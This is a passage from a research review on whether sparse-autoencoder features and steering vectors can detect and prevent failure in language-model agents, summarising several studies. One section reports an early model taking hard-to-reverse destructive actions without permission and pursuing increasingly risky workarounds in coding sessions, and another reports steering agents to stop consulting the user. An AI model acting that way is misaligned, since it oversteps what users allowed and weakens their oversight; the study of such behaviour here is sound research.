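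Timing also matters, because an agent may no longer be able to recover when the signal is clearest. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the ability to predict failure matches the ability to prevent it. They took 1,864 runs by two agents on three benchmarks, returned to each step before the last, inserted a message, and let the agent finish. This produced about 82,000 continuations. Each message came from the agent's own reflection, a critic, a stronger model, or notes on past failures.

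They compared these results with 14 measures of the model's uncertainty at each step. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, a classifier that combined the measures detected failed runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the measures that best detected failure were not the best at finding the steps where a message helped. The rank correlation between the two abilities was −0.12 for one agent and −0.41 for the other. The probability that the model assigned to its own step being correct was the most consistent indicator of where a message helped, but it was among the worst at detecting failure.

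There may be no single best moment to intervene. Within a run, the steps where a message helped differed among the four kinds of message, with correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19 between kinds. Li and colleagues changed the agent's text rather than its activations, so feature steering could behave differently. A failure feature would still need to pass the same test.

An intervention can also ruin runs that would have succeeded. On AppWorld, a message at a random step of a successful run lowered its score by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an intervention rescues a share *r* of failing runs and breaks a share *b* of successful ones, and the agent fails in a share *p* of runs, the success rate changes by

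$$r\,p - b\,(1 - p)$$

Intervening in every run raises an agent's success rate only if its failure rate *p* is greater than *b*/(*r* + *b*), where *r* is the share of failing runs the intervention rescues and *b* is the share of successful runs it breaks. With *r* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, for example, the intervention helps only an agent that fails more than a quarter of the time. By the same rule, Tahimic and Cheng's code steering would fix more solutions than it breaks only at a failure rate above 78%. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) recommends checking this rule on 50 to 100 tasks before deployment. When *b* is greater than *r*, the paper recommends running the agent more than once and choosing the best attempt.

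For an agent that fails often, detecting failure may add little benefit over always intervening. Qwen3.6-35B succeeded in 52.5% of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. Always intervening during the run raised this to 69.0%, and using a monitor that Li and colleagues trained to select when to intervene raised it to 71.1%.

### Detection and steering on the same benchmark

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from automatic labels for SAE features. In the steering test, each method had to make the model work a concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language-model judge gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall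 score zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
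| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst steering methods. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. These results give little reason to expect that the dictionary feature that best separates failed runs from successful ones will also be good for changing the outcome.

The difference vector also beat the labelled SAE feature in about 59% of comparisons. Templeton and colleagues had found the opposite for most of the concepts they tried, but they used only one or two examples of each. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples, half with the concept and half without.

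They acknowledge that the SAEs' poor results partly reflect poor labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. If a feature's label is wrong, steering with that feature will produce a different concept from the one the judge scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation by replacing the labels. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches for each of 11 forums. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. For several forums, steering scored about as well as LoRA, but still below prompting.

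This shows that some SAE features steer well, but the test was easier than the original. Wu and colleagues started from a fixed list of concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a good feature. If a dictionary has no "task finished" feature, a developer who needs one can't switch to another concept. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for checking what a feature means than for production.

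### Learning which feature to amplify

If neither labels nor detection scores identify the features that improve an answer, one could select features by their effects. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network to do this for Gemma 2 2B. At every token the model writes, the network reads the activation at one layer and picks a single SAE feature *i*. The activation then becomes

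$$x' = x + c\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction and *c* is a strength estimated from examples that the model gets right. On question-answering tasks, the network earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and training makes choices that lead to rewards more likely. The method leaves a record of which feature it amplified at each token.

The gains were mostly small. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 54.6% to 55.7%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it rose from 52.1% to 55.4%, but most of this gain came from making the model answer with one of the four letters. In one comparison, restricting the output to those letters gave 55.2% and the learned steering gave 55.6%.

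The largest gain was on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The score rose from 41.5% to 49.1%, but always amplifying the most active feature, with no learning, reached 48.0%. The learned choice of feature helped more clearly on social bias questions that gave too little information to answer, scoring 65.9% compared with 59.9% for the most active feature and 60.2% without steering.

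The labels of the chosen features were a poor guide to their effects. Amplifying a feature labelled as being about emotional relationships fixed calculations of speed, while amplifying one labelled as being about mathematical notation failed on some arithmetic. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) similarly argues that a label based on a feature's strongest examples can describe when the feature is active instead of what it controls. So the feature that best helps a model avoid errors might have a label unrelated to errors.

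A second network used the activation to estimate the chance of a correct answer, much like the value estimates in reinforcement learning. On MMLU, its estimates differed clearly between right and wrong answers but hardly differed between the answers that steering fixed and those it broke. Such an estimate can therefore help distinguish right answers from wrong ones without indicating whether an intervention will help.

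Cho, Wu and Koshiyama didn't test agents. In principle, researchers could use the same method to reward a network for completing a web-browsing or coding task, then check the record of its choices to see whether it ever picks a feature for failure or completion.

### Calm agents and destructive actions

The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview describes steering experiments on real coding sessions in which an early version of the model had taken a hard-to-reverse action without permission. Anthropic's researchers cut each record just before that action and had the model continue from there many times while they added vectors to the residual stream at every token. They tried a large set of emotion vectors, vectors for personality traits and SAE features.

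Vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for negative emotions such as frustration and paranoia, and for traits such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", had the opposite effect. Anthropic found that deliberating before acting generally made destructive actions less likely, seemingly because the model paid more attention to the risks. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it deliberate first.

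The data fit the explanation that steering the model toward positive emotions increases destructive actions by reducing deliberation. Anthropic could test this more directly by steering the model while preventing it from deliberating. If destructive actions still increased, less deliberation couldn't be the whole explanation.

The published effects are differences between adding a vector and subtracting it, so they don't show how either compares with no steering. If destructive actions occur in 30% of continuations with a vector added and 20% with it subtracted, the difference is ten percentage points. That difference could come entirely from adding the vector, if the unsteered rate is 20%, or entirely from subtracting it, if the unsteered rate is 30%. It would also not show whether a vector reduces destructive actions both when added and when subtracted.

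Anthropic found this kind of effect with the unsafe-code feature from the session of increasingly risky workarounds. Subtracting its direction made the model work on the task by ordinary means, without considering the risky approach. Adding it also suppressed the risky behaviour, because the model then often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. This happened at strengths well below those that make the output incoherent.

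In some other sessions, moderately amplifying a feature tied to a forbidden action made that action more common, and only stronger amplification led to refusals. Anthropic interprets such features as representing both the action and the fact that it is bad, so that a small increase makes the model think of the action and a large one triggers its tendency to refuse. As support, Anthropic notes that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the unsafe-code feature are all negative and intense, with "hateful" at the top. However, the similarity is weak, with a cosine of only 0.13 for the closest three.

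#### Persistence or caution?

An error feature could have a similar double effect. Steering moderately with a "this attempt has failed" feature might make an agent try another workaround, while steering strongly might make it stop and ask for help, since both are reasonable reactions to failure. The "persist-after-failure" feature is an obvious one to test, but the card doesn't report steering with it.

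If the "frustrated" vector partly represents things going wrong, as its early peak in the run with 847 failed commands suggests, then the frustration result is some evidence that this representation makes agents more cautious. But every continuation in the steering experiment began just before a destructive action, and the vector might have a different effect on an agent deciding whether to repeat a harmless command.

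Amplifying an error feature to make an agent admit failure could therefore make it more aggressive, and suppressing the feature to prevent aggressive workarounds could keep the agent from noticing its mistakes. Testing several strengths in both directions would at least reveal these effects. The results may also change as a model develops, because Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during the model's later training.

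### Five traits or one?

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tried to steer an agent's persistence directly, along with its autonomy, eagerness to use tools, willingness to take risks (which Yap calls risk calibration) and deference to the user. Yap trained nine SAEs on different layers of the model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B.

For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts that should bring out a lot or a little of it. A linear probe then learned to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the SAE's feature strengths. Yap multiplied each feature's decoder direction by its weight in the probe and added up the results:

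$$v = \sum_i w_i\, d_i$$

Each steering vector therefore combines many features. In the one for autonomy, 48 features account for half of the probe's squared weights.

The agent worked on 50 short scenarios with tools for searching the web, running code, handling files and asking the user a question. Yap ran each scenario once without steering and once under each of 35 steering conditions, for 1,800 runs in total. Without steering, 78% of the agent's tool calls were questions to the user. Steering with the autonomy vector at twice its original length cut questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The increase in other tool calls was a large effect (Cohen's *d* = 1.01). At five times the original length, the agent stopped using tools.

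The other vectors had much the same effect. All five made the agent ask fewer questions, even the one for deference, which should have made it ask more. Yap concludes that the supposed traits mostly lie on a single "agency axis", from deferring to the user to acting independently. This axis describes the agent's behaviour rather than a direction in its activations, where the five vectors are nearly perpendicular.

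The evidence for a single axis is weaker for persistence and risk-taking than for the other three traits. Yap counts a run as autonomous if it contains no question to the user, so an agent that does nothing also counts as autonomous. The persistence and risk-taking vectors had the largest effects on this measure (*d* = 1.29), but neither significantly increased the number of other tool calls. They seem to have suppressed questions more than they increased independent action. The persistence vector even reduced the number of turns, Yap's measure of persistence.

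Steering with random directions would be especially useful here, because the unsteered agent's main habit was asking questions, and any sufficiently strong disturbance might break that habit. All 35 steering conditions used trait vectors, so the experiment can't rule this out. A general disturbance is a weaker explanation for why the kinds of tool call differed between vectors. With the autonomy vector, 48% of calls ran code, whereas with the tool-use vector at three times its length, 88% were web searches.

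Yap also found that a probe could fit its labels well without yielding a vector that controlled the behaviour. The probes for risk-taking and tool use used the same SAE and explained 79.5% and 79.2% of the variance in their labels, respectively. The tool-use vector made the agent use more tools, but the risk-taking vector only made it ask fewer questions. However, the probes predicted which kind of prompt the model had read, not what the agent did next, so the risk-taking probe may simply have detected the wording of the prompts.

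The autonomy vector had no detectable effect when Yap added it only while the model was writing, but it worked when added only while the model was reading its prompt. With 50 scenarios per condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect during writing. If other agents also settle on a course of action while reading, steering that an alarm triggers once the agent is writing its next action may come too late to change that action.

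Yap counted tool calls and didn't measure whether the agent completed its tasks, so an agent that acts more independently might also fail more often.

### Has anyone steered success or failure across environments?

No published experiment appears to have steered a single feature for success, failure or completion in a language-model agent across several environments. In the closest work, *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) used differences between successful and failed runs to steer agents in four environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, online shopping, elementary science experiments and movement around a grid.

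For each new task, the system looks up eight similar past tasks and collects the differences in activations between good and bad attempts, or between useful and wasted steps within failed attempts. It extracts the main direction of these differences and adds it to the residual stream while the agent works. The table compares this method with a fixed vector that averages the differences over the whole dataset, and with written instructions based on past runs. Scores are out of 100 and averaged over the four environments.

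| Model | No steering | Fixed vector | Vector from similar tasks | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B | 22.6 | 18.6 | 28.9 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1 | 16.8 | 31.4 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6 | 22.8 | 36.3 | 37.9 |

The fixed vector made all three models worse on average. A second kind of fixed vector left the averages within about two points of those without steering. These results count against a simple "success direction" that works in any task, although they don't rule out a more precise one. Steering with vectors from similar tasks helped, and combining it with the written instructions gave the best averages for all three models. Zhao, Tan and colleagues don't report a comparison with random directions.

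The same study has another example of activations that predicted success but did not help produce it. In Qwen3-4B, a linear classifier separated the activations of successful and failed runs with 88% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the environment. Yet the fixed vector lowered this model's score in every environment. On the grid tasks, where the classifier was 99.5% accurate, the score fell from 18.8 to 3.5. This may be because the activations come from the last token of a finished run, when the outcome may already be obvious from the text. A vector from that point could represent how a successful run ends instead of how to make one succeed.

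Zhao, Tan and colleagues also trained a sparse dictionary with only 16 features on Qwen3-4B's activations in ALFWorld. One feature, labeled "EarlyStop" for declaring a task complete too soon, was active on 40.0% of steps in failed runs and 8.0% in successful ones. The language model that wrote the label was given these percentages, so the label isn't independent evidence that the feature tracks failure. The percentages also imply that failed runs contain about 89% of all steps, which makes it less impressive that about 98% of the feature's activity falls in them.

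Some of the steering vectors pointed away from EarlyStop, and in one example the feature became less active when the researchers steered the agent. But they didn't steer with EarlyStop alone, and they report the dictionary only for ALFWorld. The steering vectors' effect on EarlyStop was strongest when a vector combined a moderate number of past tasks, and weakened as the researchers added less similar tasks. Preventing an early stop may therefore require a somewhat different change in each kind of task.

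Robot research has the same gap. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) includes a baseline that steers robot policies with the difference in SAE feature strengths between successes and failures. The baseline uses a separate SAE for each task, so no feature carries over between tasks, and each steering vector combines many features.

Li and colleagues' method would suit the missing experiment well. A researcher could choose one failure feature using coding tasks, then weaken or strengthen that same feature at each step of saved runs from several environments, instead of inserting a message, and let the agent finish each time. Repeating this with random features would show whether any improvement is specific to the chosen feature, and including runs that originally succeeded would show how many of them fail after the change.
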